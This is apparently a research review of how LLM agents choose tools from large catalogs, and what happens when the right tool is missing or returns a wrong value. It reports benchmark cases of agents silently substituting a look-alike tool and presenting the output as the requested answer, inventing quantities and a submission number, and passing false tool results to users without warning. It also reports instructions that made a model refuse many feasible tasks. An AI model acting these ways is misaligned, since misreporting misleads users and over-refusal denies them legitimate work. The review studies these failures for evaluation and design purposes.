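| 1 | 65.0% | 0.3% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 84.2% | 1.4% | 6.0 |
| 20 | 87.5% | 5.4% | 4.0 |
| 50 | 90.8% | 13.5% | 2.7 |
| 370 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

By this measure the best list has one tool, yet Sonnet 4.6 made more correct calls with five. This mismatch comes from the measure itself. Doubling $k$ subtracts one bit, which only a doubling of the success rate can offset, and the rate can't double once it exceeds 50%. The measure is therefore useful for spotting a list that succeeds because it is long, but a developer shouldn't simply maximise it.

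Repantis and colleagues used the idea to train a small program that goes down the ranked list and decides after each tool whether to stop. The program scores $\log_2(N/k)$ points if the list contains the right tool when it stops, and zero otherwise. With BM25 on BFCL, its lists averaged 7.4 tools and included the right one 90.3% of the time, almost as often as a fixed list of 50.

Much of that benefit came simply from letting the list length vary. A simpler reward, without the correction for chance, led to lists averaging 6.4 tools that included the right one 88.9% of the time. The program also needs search scores that help identify the right tool. On another benchmark, MetaTool, where BM25 ranked the right tool first for only 33% of requests, the program showed an average of 80.7 tools out of 100. The sensible length therefore depends on the search and the request.

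Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, take the argument further. If $R$ of the $N$ tools are relevant and one is enough for success, a random list succeeds with probability

$P_{\text{rand}} = 1 - \dbinom{N-R}{k} \Big/ \dbinom{N}{k}$

One example is an agent with 58 tools, 4 of which are relevant to the task. A random list of 5 tools contains at least one relevant tool 31% of the time, and a random list of 20 does 83% of the time. A list of all 58 always contains one, regardless of the search method. A developer who reports a 99% success rate when the list length $k$ is large may therefore have shown nothing about the quality of the search.

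The paper also links this collapse to agents choosing wrong tools, but that doesn't follow from the mathematics. The formula describes which tools go on the list, not which one the model then chooses. In the tests by Kate and colleagues with the longest lists, GPT-4o was given every tool, so BoR was zero, but it still got most of the simple requests right. The paper's only test with a language model involved sorting documents by topic, with 50 requests per setting. The unnamed model's accuracy fell from 66% with 10 documents found by BM25 to 50% with 100. This is some evidence that long lists distract models, but the paper didn't test an agent choosing tools.

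The standard of "at least one relevant tool" is also too weak for near-identical tools. All three inflation tools look relevant to a question about wages and prices. If only the headline tool is correct, a random list of 20 out of 58 tools contains it 34% of the time, not 83%. A search that reliably finds it therefore improves on random selection by much more than the formula with $R = 4$ suggests.

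### Tool search in commercial agents

Anthropic added a search step to its developer platform in November 2025. Developers mark tools as deferred, and the model starts with little more than the search tool, which takes up about 500 tokens. When a task requires another tool, the model searches and receives the definitions of three to five tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that in an internal test with large tool libraries, search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

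Both models are now old, and the smaller gain for the newer one suggests that search matters less as models get better at handling long lists. Anthropic also says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and using the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names like `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. A search for a tool to send a notification would probably return both.

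OpenAI offers tool search with GPT-5.4 and later models. Its *Using GPT-5.4* says tool search improves tool selection in real deployments but gives no figure. In OpenAI's own test on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with all 36 servers available, search cut token use by 47% with no loss of accuracy, according to *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Anthropic's measured benefits included better accuracy, which may be because the two companies used different models and tests.

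Results can be worse on larger catalogs. Arcade, which sells tools and infrastructure for agents, tried Anthropic's search on about 4,000 tools and reports that the search found the right tool about 60% of the time. Arcade has a commercial interest in the result, but the figure is believable given the ToolRet scores.

Some of these products search by words. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI ranks MCP tools with BM25, according to *MCP Tool Search by Default* (2026), and one version of Anthropic's search matches text patterns. A search for "inflation" would find none of the three original inflation tools, because their descriptions mention only consumer prices, but it would find the vaguely described `inflation_yoy` on the other server. Both rewritten descriptions contain the word, so the search would find the headline and core tools, but it would return them together.

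### Filtering by preconditions and effects

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, argue that a tool can match a request and still be the wrong one to show at that moment. For example, an agent that has to find an email and reply to it doesn't need a sending tool until it has found the email. Their method, Causal Minimal Tool Filtering, gives every tool a contract that lists what the tool needs and what it produces. A planning program uses these contracts to choose the next tool, and the model sees only that tool.

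The main example is the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM." In simplified form, with some inputs filled in for illustration, the contracts are:

```
search_events   needs: date, event_description   produces: event_id
create_event    needs: date, event_description   produces: event_created
update_event    needs: event_id, new_time        produces: event_updated
delete_event    needs: event_id                  produces: event_deleted
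```

The starting state is the set of things already known: `date`, `event_description` and `new_time`. The goal is `event_updated`. The program then looks for the shortest route from one to the other:

1. The goal isn't in the starting state, so the program looks for tools whose needs are already met. These are `search_events` and `create_event`.
2. It works out the state that each would lead to, without calling either. One adds `event_id` and the other adds `event_created`.
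3. Neither state contains the goal, so it continues from both. Once `event_id` is known, `update_event` becomes possible and produces `event_updated`.
4. The shortest route is therefore `search_events`, then `update_event`. The program shows the model only `search_events`.
5. The model writes the arguments and makes the call. The program adds `event_id` to the state and plans again, and this time it shows only `update_event`.

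The deleting tool also becomes possible after the search, but the model never sees it, because deleting the appointment doesn't lead to the goal.

Babu and Iyer tested the method on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, with a catalog of 100 invented tools. They compared six ways of deciding which tools to show, using two Claude models (3.5 Haiku and Sonnet 4) and two Amazon models (Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Pro Preview), for a total of 2,448 runs.

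| What the model sees | Task success | Wrong calls per task | Tools per step | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 0.83 | 1.25 | 100 | 24,569 |
| Top 5 by keywords | 0.61 | 2.36 | 5 | 4,407 |
| Top 10 by keywords | 0.72 | 1.93 | 10 | 5,039 |
| Every tool whose needs are met | 0.65 | 1.98 | 5.73 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest route | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.90 | 2,555 |
| Next tool on the route only | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2,405 |

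Keyword search did worse than showing every tool, probably because it often left out the tool needed for the next step. Even occasional omissions add up over a task. If a search listed the right tool 85% of the time at each step, it would do so at every step of a three-step task only 61% of the time.

In the fourth row, the models did worse than with all 100 tools, even though they had only about six to choose from. The next tool was always among them, because its preconditions are always met. The models may have done worse because this filter hides the tools for later steps. A model asked to move an appointment might be given `search_events` and `create_event` but nothing that updates an event, and so create a new one. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

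The 0.99 in the last row is little evidence of how models choose, because the model had only one tool to call. The planner chose that tool, and the benchmark gave the planner the correct starting state and goal. Babu and Iyer also invented the tools and supplied their contracts, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method would work with contracts extracted from real documentation. The fifth row is better evidence about the models, since they sometimes saw two or more tools and nearly always picked the right one.

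The filter raised the success rate of two of the four models, Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.48 to 0.94 and Nova 2 Pro Preview from 0.83 to 1.00. Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all the tools visible, so for them the filter mainly saved tokens. That may be its main benefit for today's stronger models on tasks this simple.

The wrong calls in the table aren't a count of wrong substitutions either, because any departure from a task's one approved sequence of tools counted as wrong. Nova 2 Lite made 1.10 such calls per task with all tools visible and still never failed a task, which means many of those calls did no lasting harm. If the agent picked a tool for which the task had no prepared result, it received an error, whereas a real calendar would have created the duplicate appointment and reported success.

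### When two contracts look the same

*Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (2026) brings part of this idea into ordinary search by lowering a tool's score when its parameters don't fit the request. Neither that penalty nor a list of needs can separate the inflation tools, which both take a month. Their effects have to differ, and in a simple contract they don't:

```
get_core_cpi_change_12m   needs: month   produces: inflation_rate
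get_cpi_change_12m        needs: month   produces: inflation_rate
```

If the goal is `inflation_rate`, both tools reach it in one step. Babu and Iyer's algorithm records the states it has reached and ignores any tool that leads to one of them again, so it would keep whichever inflation tool came first in the catalog and drop the other. In an alphabetical catalog, the core tool comes first, so the model would get only the wrong tool for every request for the headline rate. If the shortlist included both tools, the model could still choose the right one.

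The contract has to state what the number means:

```
get_core_cpi_change_12m
    needs:    month
    produces: consumer_price_change(period = 12 months,
              coverage = all items except food and energy)

get_cpi_change_12m
    needs:    month
    produces: consumer_price_change(period = 12 months,
              coverage = all items)
```

The planner can now distinguish the tools, but only if the goal is equally precise. If the goal were `consumer_price_change` with no coverage given, the tools would still tie. The benchmark supplied the goal with the task. In ordinary use, a person or a model would have to infer from a question about wages and consumer prices that the goal should cover all items. If a model specifies core coverage instead, the planner will choose the core tool.

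## What agents do when the right tool is missing

An agent that can't see the right tool may still find a good way to answer, or it may call the most similar tool and report the result as if it were what the user wanted. In a benchmark that removes a necessary tool, 17 models each handled between 38% and 97% of the tasks correctly. Telling a model to stop when it lacks a tool helps some models but makes others refuse work they could have done.

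### Two causes and five responses

A tool can be missing because the catalog never contained it or because the search step left it off the shortlist. The model can't tell which from the list alone. Suppose the agent with the inflation tools sees only `get_cpi_index` and `get_core_cpi_change_12m` when a user asks whether wages kept up with consumer prices. It has five main options:

- It can abstain, by telling the user that it has no tool for the headline rate or by asking whether core inflation would do.
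- It can search again in different words. This helps only if the catalog contains the headline tool and the agent can run searches itself.
- It can work out the answer without a tool. This is fine for arithmetic, but for last month's inflation rate the model would have to guess.
- It can combine other tools. Two calls to the index tool and a division give the correct 4.4%.
- It can call the core tool and report 3.6% as the rise in consumer prices, which is a wrong substitution.

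The agent could also call the core tool and tell the user which measure it used. That doesn't answer the question, but it gives the user a chance to notice the problem. An experiment that records only whether the agent stopped would not distinguish this from a silent substitution.

### Mathematics problems without the right tools

*ToolMATH* tests how well agents manage with the wrong tools. Its tools are small Python functions that a language model wrote from the steps of worked solutions in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. After checks and repairs, the set contained 12,369 tools for 7,699 problems.

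Each problem has its own gold tools. For the distractors, the researchers used tools from other problems at five levels of similarity:

1. random tools from other branches of mathematics
2. random tools from the whole pool
3. random tools from the same branch
4. the tools with embeddings closest to those of the gold tools
5. the tools that share the most keywords with the gold tools, with embeddings to break ties

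The agent gets the gold tools alone, the gold tools with 5 to 50 distractors, or the distractors alone. The table compares results with only the gold tools to results with only five Level 3 distractors. Llama's overall score with gold tools is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Tools available | Problems where it called a tool | Correct when it called a tool | Correct overall |
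|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Gold | 90.7% | 23.7% | about 21.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Distractors | 92.9% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| Claude 4.6 | Gold | 65.6% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Claude 4.6 | Distractors | 15.2% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gold | 5.4% | 90.4% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Distractors | 17.6% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | Gold | 3.9% | 100% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | Distractors | 0.3% | 100% | 99.0% |

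Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, kept calling tools at the same rate after the right ones had gone. It would often have done better with no tools at all. A breakdown by problem length, which seems to use a much smaller sample of problems, includes its scores with Level 1 distractors:

| Dependent steps in the problem | No tools | Gold tools | 5 distractors only | 50 distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
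| 2 | 57% | 61% | 20% | 48% |
| 3 | 30% | 45% | 14% | 38% |
| 4 | 22% | 39% | 9% | 34% |
| 5 | 18% | 21% | 7% | 24% |

A list of fifty wrong tools did much less harm than a list of five. A longer list is more likely to include something useful, such as a general arithmetic function, so some of the extra correct answers may come from legitimate combinations of tools, though the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't report how many of Llama's wrong answers came from believable results, so Llama's 92.9% call rate is not a rate of wrong substitutions.

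GPT-5 called tools in only 0.3% of problems when the right ones were missing, but it called them in only 3.9% when they were available, so the low rate is not evidence of caution. It mostly solved the problems itself, which is possible in mathematics because the question contains everything needed for the answer. Reasoning alone can't supply something like last month's price data. The benchmark also gives no credit for abstaining, so GPT-5's 99.0% result is not evidence that it would report that a tool is missing when the data are available only through that tool.

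Claude 4.6's call rate fell from 65.6% to 15.2%, a clearer sign that it detected the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro called tools more often when only distractors were available, and it was right in 99.4% of those problems. Either the tools were usable or the model ignored unhelpful results.

Some distractors were probably usable. The researchers removed each problem's own gold tools from the pool of distractors, but not equivalent tools made from other problems. They also added suffixes to repeated names, as in `solve_linear_a` and `solve_linear_b`. At Levels 4 and 5, where the distractors are chosen as the closest matches, an agent with only distractors may therefore have a tool that does exactly what it needs.

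This could also explain why Llama 3 8B unexpectedly did better with similar distractors than with random ones when the gold tools were also available. Of the problems it solved with gold tools alone, it still solved 66% to 68% with random distractors added, but 77% and 73% with the two more similar kinds. Qwen2.5 7B showed the expected pattern, keeping 94% at Level 1 and 87% at Level 5. GPT-4o mini stayed at about 90% throughout. Some of these losses may be ordinary variation between runs.

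Longer problems were harder even when agents had only the right tools. In that setting, GPT-4o mini solved 88% of two-step problems, 60% of six-step problems and 33% of seven-step problems. The accuracy of the three older models also fell sharply as they made more tool calls, while Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 stayed accurate over the lengths observed. But GPT-5 avoided long chains of calls, so its high accuracy is little evidence of how well it would handle them.

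The paper's detailed figures only weakly support its finding that similar distractors did the most harm on long problems. On six-step problems, GPT-4o mini averaged 63% with Level 4 distractors and 60% with Level 5, no worse than with gold tools alone. The groups with seven or more steps seem to contain only about 15 and 7 problems, too few to be conclusive.

The researchers also built a harder set of 329 problems with 362 handwritten tools, where the tools matter more. On its five-step problems, Qwen2.5 7B scored 12% without tools and 54% with the gold tools. On this set too, models scored much lower with only distractors than with the gold tools, especially on longer problems.

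### Tasks that need the missing tool

*AgentAbstain* rewards abstaining, and many of its tasks depend on records that the model can reach only through tools. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, there is one task the agent should complete and another with a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, where the agent should refuse or ask the user what to do. The agent scores a point only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

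In the "insufficient tools" category, which has 34 pairs, the user's instruction stays the same but a necessary tool disappears. This was the easiest of the eight categories, with a mean score of 67% across 17 models. The hardest, in which sources contradict each other, had a mean of 28%. These are some of the results for missing tools:

| Model | Both tasks right | Abstained, among pairs where it completed the other task |
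|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 47.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 lost points only on the tasks it should have completed. Whenever it completed the possible version of a task, it also abstained on the impossible one. Each model attempted each task once, and a single pair is worth about three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

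These scores may be better than agents would achieve with near-identical tools. In the published examples, the instruction requires a specific step, such as verifying that supplies are available before requesting them, so the gap is easy to see if no tool can verify anything. An agent with only the core inflation tool, however, would see a tool that appears to fit. The benchmark does not deliberately set up cases like this.

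Some models substituted another tool when the right one was missing. In one task, the agent had to read an application on a university's financial-aid portal, but `read_portal_application` was missing. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o called other tools and reported their conclusions as if they had read the application. Gemini 3 Flash told the user that no payment schedule had been posted, although the tool it had called could only return data on whether exemptions were consistent. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and all three Claude models tested declined to substitute.

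In another task, the `count_words` tool was missing. The agent correctly told the user this, but still carried on with the later steps, acting on work it hadn't been able to do properly. A user who reads only the final result could miss the disclosure.

Gemini 3 Flash also failed without substituting a tool. When asked to verify and request disaster supplies, it called no tools and invented the quantities, including 1,200 bottles of water, and a submission number. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the missing tool and offered the user three ways to proceed.

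A bad substitution can be hard to tell from a sensible workaround. In a related task, a user wanted a trip cancelled only if the traveler's identity could be verified, but the verification tool was broken. Claude Opus 4.7 checked the identity against the user's account record instead and cancelled the trip. The benchmark counts this as a failure, which is right if the user required that particular check but harsh if they only wanted the identity confirmed. The judge's instructions also count any workaround for a missing tool as a failure, which is fair only if no workaround could do the job. Human reviewers found 94% to 98% of sampled pairs well designed, so most of these verdicts are probably sound.

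### Removing the tools that every successful run used

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, automated the creation of impossible tasks from existing benchmarks. Experts had to inspect the tasks by hand for ToolBeHonest, a 2024 benchmark on the same problem. Leading models of the time scored only 37% to 45% at recognising ToolBeHonest's unsolvable tasks, according to *AgentAbstain*.

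The new method starts with a task that GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 can all complete. If $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the sets of tools the three models used, the tools common to all of them are

$C = S_1 \cap S_2 \cap S_3$

One method removes the set of tools that every model used, $C$, from the available tools $T$, which leaves $T' = T \setminus C$. If one model searched for a product, checked a review and placed an order, while the others only searched and ordered, the method would remove the search and order tools but keep the review tool.

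The method produced 1,036 tasks from four benchmarks. Human reviewers checked 283 of them and judged 94.7% impossible. In 8 of the 15 exceptions, an equivalent tool remained. For example, the method had removed a dictionary from one task but left a wiki and a search engine. Using either would be legitimate, but the study counts it as an error.

Cheng and colleagues told every model to check whether the task was possible before starting and, if a tool was missing, to reply with "STOP" and describe what was missing. They also forbade models from falling back on their own knowledge or trying workarounds with unrelated tools. But GPT-5.5 failed to stop on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, GPT-OSS-120B on 24.3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 54.6% and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Runs that continued used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped.

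Most of these failures were probably not substitutions. Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 runs that they classed as correct answers to impossible tasks, and in 91 the model had answered directly instead of using tools. They suggest that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. However, for every model on every benchmark, their count of these "correct" runs equals the number of runs that failed to stop. The count probably includes wrong answers, because it is hard to believe that every run that continued gave a correct one.

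If the 100 inspected runs are typical of all the runs that continued, at most about 9% of the runs that continued could have involved a substituted tool. For GPT-5.5, that would be at most about 2% of the impossible tasks. This estimate is very rough, because the 100 runs came from a mix of models and the nine possible substitutions among them may not have been substitutions.

Splitting the work between a model that plans and a model that acts seemed to help a great deal. With Qwen3.5-122B planning and GPT-OSS-120B acting, the system failed to stop on only 2.6% of impossible tasks. But these pairs ran only on impossible tasks, so a planner that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%. The result is promising, but the pairs still need to be tested on tasks they can complete.

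### A "no suitable tool" option

In some experiments, such as the one by Repantis and colleagues, the model has to pick a tool even when the shortlist has left out the right one. A developer can avoid this by adding an option such as:

```
no_suitable_tool(missing)
    Call this if none of the visible tools can answer the request
    as the user asked it. Describe the tool that is needed.
```

The program can also use the description in a call to this function to search the catalog again, and turn to the user only if that fails. An unnecessary refusal then does less harm when the right tool exists but isn't on the shortlist.

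Both *AgentAbstain* and Cheng and colleagues tested such an option in words rather than as a tool. Many models continued even when the STOP instruction gave them a clear way out. The study has no comparison without that instruction, so we can't tell how much the option helped.

*AgentAbstain* includes a comparison in which the model received either a mild instruction, which allowed it to decline or ask a question, or a strong one, which required it to refuse if any check failed and prohibited replacing a required tool with another. The results cover all eight categories, not only missing tools.

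| Model | Added instruction | Completed possible tasks | Abstained on impossible tasks | Both right | Abstained on possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Mild | 86.8% | 65.5% | 55.6% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strong | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mild | 80.5% | 58.4% | 47.8% | 14.5% |
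| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strong | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mild | 65.9% | 87.7% | 55.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 40.7% |

Both instructions improved the overall scores of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had abstained too rarely. Claude Opus 4.7 already abstained often, and the instructions made it refuse so many feasible tasks that its overall score fell.

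A model can abstain more often because it has become better at spotting impossible tasks or because it has become readier to refuse anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. If $H$ is the rate of abstaining on impossible tasks and $F$ is the rate on possible ones, the model's ability to tell them apart is

$d' = z(H) - z(F)$

where $z$ converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. The strong instruction raised $d'$ from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.32 to 1.80 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so both also became better at telling the tasks apart. For Claude Opus 4.7 it barely moved, from 1.73 to 1.77. That model mainly became readier to refuse.

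Half the tasks in this benchmark are impossible, whereas a well-equipped agent might lack the right tool for only a few percent of requests. If 5% of requests were impossible and the rates in the table still held, the strong instruction would lead Gemini 3 Flash to abstain correctly about 16 more times per 1,000 requests but to complete about 67 fewer possible tasks. The instruction would be worth using only if a failure to abstain did more than four times as much harm as a lost task. Claude Opus 4.7 would abstain correctly about 7 more times and complete about 187 fewer tasks, so a failure to abstain would have to be about 27 times as harmful as a lost task. DeepSeek V4 Pro would abstain correctly about 12 more times without completing fewer tasks.

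A developer should therefore test the `no_suitable_tool` option on both requests the agent can fulfil and requests it can't. For near-identical tools, the requests it can't fulfil should include some where the right tool is absent but its closest look-alike is visible, because a model that treats core inflation data as an answer to a question about wages is unlikely to call `no_suitable_tool`.

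## How a wrong result spreads through later steps

Agents use the result of a tool call in summaries, calculations and further calls, and by the end there may be no record of which tool a number came from. In experiments where tools returned false but plausible results, agents often passed them on to the user, even when they could answer the question correctly without the tool. The harm depends on the question, since the same wrong inflation rate can reverse one conclusion and leave another unchanged.

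### From a tool result to a claim

Suppose the agent with the inflation tools has already found that wages rose by 4.1%. It then picks the core tool, and the error moves through the task like this:

```
Call         get_core_cpi_change_12m("2026-10")
Result       3.6
Summary      Wages rose 4.1% and inflation was 3.6%.
Calculation  1.041 / 1.036 - 1 = 0.005
Claim        Wages outpaced prices. Real pay rose by about 0.5%.
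```

The word "core" appears only in the call. While the call is still in the context, the agent can look back and see what the 3.6 measures. The summary leaves out "core", and from then on 3.6% is labeled only "inflation". The calculation is correct for the numbers it uses, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

Agents on long tasks routinely make such summaries. When the context fills up, the program has a model condense it and continues from the shorter version, a step called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor all work this way, and each new summary builds on the previous one, so a lost detail stays lost unless the agent fetches it again. The agent also writes the summary before it knows the next question, so it may see no reason to keep "core". *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) lists exceptions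 and fine distinctions among the first things that summaries lose.

Agents also act on summaries that are wrong. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a summary. Earlier tool outputs supported only 4 of those entries, contradicted 3, and gave no support for the other 22. Since the analysis covers only failed runs, it doesn't show how often summaries mislead agents. Comparing entries with tool outputs might also miss a wrong substitution, because the entry would match what the wrong tool returned.

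A wrong result can also determine later calls. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) study agents that use the right tool on the wrong record. If an agent selects the wrong customer account and then looks up the account's owner, the lookup works properly and returns the wrong person. The agent may then email that person, and none of these steps looks inconsistent.

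Babu and Indukuri planted a wrong record at the start of 1,280 runs with eight models, and the agents then took 907 wrong actions. A rule that made agents stick to the first record they had identified raised this to 2,746, since consistency between steps helps only if the first choice was right. The increase was largest for Claude Opus 4.5, from 52 to 442.

### When the wrong value changes the conclusion

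If wages grow at rate $w$ and prices at rate $i$, real wages change by

$\dfrac{1 + w}{1 + i} - 1$

The user asked whether wages kept up with prices. Wages rose 4.1% and headline inflation was 4.4%, so real wages fell by about 0.3% and the correct answer is "no". If the agent uses the wrong tool and gets core inflation of 3.6%, real wages appear to have risen by about 0.5%, and the answer becomes "yes".

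Now suppose the user asks whether a savings account that paid 1% kept up with prices. The real return is −3.3% using the headline rate and −2.5% using the core rate. The agent makes the same mistake and its figure is off by about the same amount, but the savings lost value either way.

The harm from a wrong value depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to it. For a yes-or-no question, the answer changes only if the dividing line falls between the right value and the wrong one. Here the dividing line is the wage growth of 4.1%, which lies between 3.6% and 4.4%. For a numerical answer $f(x)$, a small error $\Delta x$ in the input changes the output by roughly

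$|\Delta f| \approx |f'(x)| \times |\Delta x|$

The multiplier $|f'(x)|$ can be large. If an agent projects living costs of 1,000 a month over 20 years, they rise to about 2,366 at 4.4% annual inflation and about 2,029 at 3.6%. If the correct rate is 4.4% and the agent uses 3.6%, an input error of 0.8 percentage points makes the projection 14% too low.

### How readily agents accept a wrong value

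An agent could still stop the error by doubting the result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how often this happens with 14 models and three tools. They took a correct tool result, changed only the part that mattered for the answer, and checked whether the false content appeared in the agent's final answer. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which it did. The override rate is the same share, but counts only questions the model usually answered correctly without a tool.

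| Tool | Task | Change to the result | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | A real value that is outdated or easy to confuse with the answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another model that summarises documents | Summaries of papers and novels | A false main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 300 arithmetic problems | A number scaled up or down by a factor of up to 2, with its sign reversed in half the cases | 35.5% | 33.5% |

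The web search test most closely resembles a wrong tool substitution. The researchers changed search results about the German chancellor to name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. When they used an unrelated value, such as "11", the rate at which agents adopted the false value fell to 12.6%. Agents reject some absurd results, but a look-alike tool is more likely to return a plausible error like the Scholz one.

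Adopting a false value is sometimes reasonable, since people give agents tools to find out what the model doesn't know. A model asked for last month's inflation rate, for example, has no remembered figure to compare with the result. The override rate is more worrying, because in those cases the model could have given the right answer.

Larger models were also vulnerable. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted roughly half of the false values, with override rates of 33% to 40%.

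Errors in two tools lowered accuracy even more. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They got over 98% right when both tools returned correct results, but only 20% to 26% when both returned false ones.

Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content came with a warning, although some models had detected the problem. When Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode adopted a false number from the code tool, its reasoning referred to a conflict 96% of the time and included the correct value 64% of the time.

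These rates can't be applied directly to wrong substitutions. An agent that has called the core inflation tool by mistake can see the tool's name and can still call the right one. In the search test, each question had one fixed false answer, so searching again would presumably have returned the same one. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of how to interpret tests with planted errors, makes the related point that two runs can contain the same error and end the same way even though only one agent had the chance to see the truth.

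*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared plausible wrong values with visible errors in multi-step tasks. The six models were reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. A program introduced one fault per run, and a model judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error message but only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They did the same in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so part of the 58.8% is probably unrelated to the fault.

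The altered values in that study were often easier to spot than a core inflation rate. The program changed numbers by 20% to 60%, and some results, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity, contradicted what the agent already knew. The core rate is 18% below the headline rate and doesn't contradict anything in the conversation.

Wrong results overturned correct answers much less often in *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that answer questions about images using tools such as text recognition and object detection. The researchers asked the model for its best answer immediately before and after each call. In 309 of the sampled calls, Qwen3-VL-30B had the right answer before the tool returned a wrong result. It switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%).

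The difference from the 56.4% override rate in web search makes sense because Liu and colleagues counted errors that the tools made by themselves, many of which may have had little to do with the question, whereas Yang and colleagues changed the answer itself. When Liu and colleagues told the model directly that a visible object was absent, it gave an average probability of 0.14 that the object was there, compared with 0.99 when the tool text was correct. The 13.9% figure is also rough, because a model decided which tool results were wrong and two rounds of its labelling disagreed on 35% of the calls.

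### Recovery after a wrong call

In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents recover from a wrong call. They cut 200 successful runs short, added a mistaken call and its result, and let an agent continue. In one version the call went to the wrong tool, and in another it had a wrong parameter value. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed without and with the mistake.

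| Model | Without wrong tool | With wrong tool | Without wrong value | With wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 82.3 | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73.1 | 73.1 | 62.7 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.8 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.5 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 50.7 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 75.3 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 50.5 |

Xiong and colleagues found that a wrong tool did little harm to the stronger models, but this is almost no evidence about near-identical tools. They picked the wrong tool at random from those unrelated to the request, so its result would usually have looked out of place. A wrong parameter value is a better comparison, because the right tool then returns the right kind of result for the wrong input. Wrong values did more harm than wrong tools to eight of the nine models tested.

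Even those losses may be underestimates, because GPT-4o judged whether the agent had completed the task and could have accepted a confident answer built on the wrong result. The canary experiment's recovery rates may be too high for plausible wrong results, since they include wrong calls that returned an error message.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) provides the best causal evidence. The study compares pairs of runs with the same task and model. In one run of each pair, a program intercepted the first tool call and replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value. For example, an agent that asked for London's weather might get Manchester's. Because the tools were simulated, Gurram could calculate the right answers and check each run against them.

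Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where every call in the altered run executed without an error, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. These pairs more closely resemble the situation after a wrong substitution, but Gurram selected them by what happened after the change, which could bias the comparison.

The models included GPT-4.1 mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind those in use in December 2026. The setup also made the tasks harder than usual because it listed the tools without their parameters. Newer models in an ordinary setup might recover more often.

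Gurram also had three language models grade the same runs against the benchmark's reference answers. According to their grades, the wrong argument raised the error rate by just 2.5 points, so an evaluation that relied on them would have missed nearly all the damage. The reference answers only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so a grader couldn't tell a right temperature from a wrong one.

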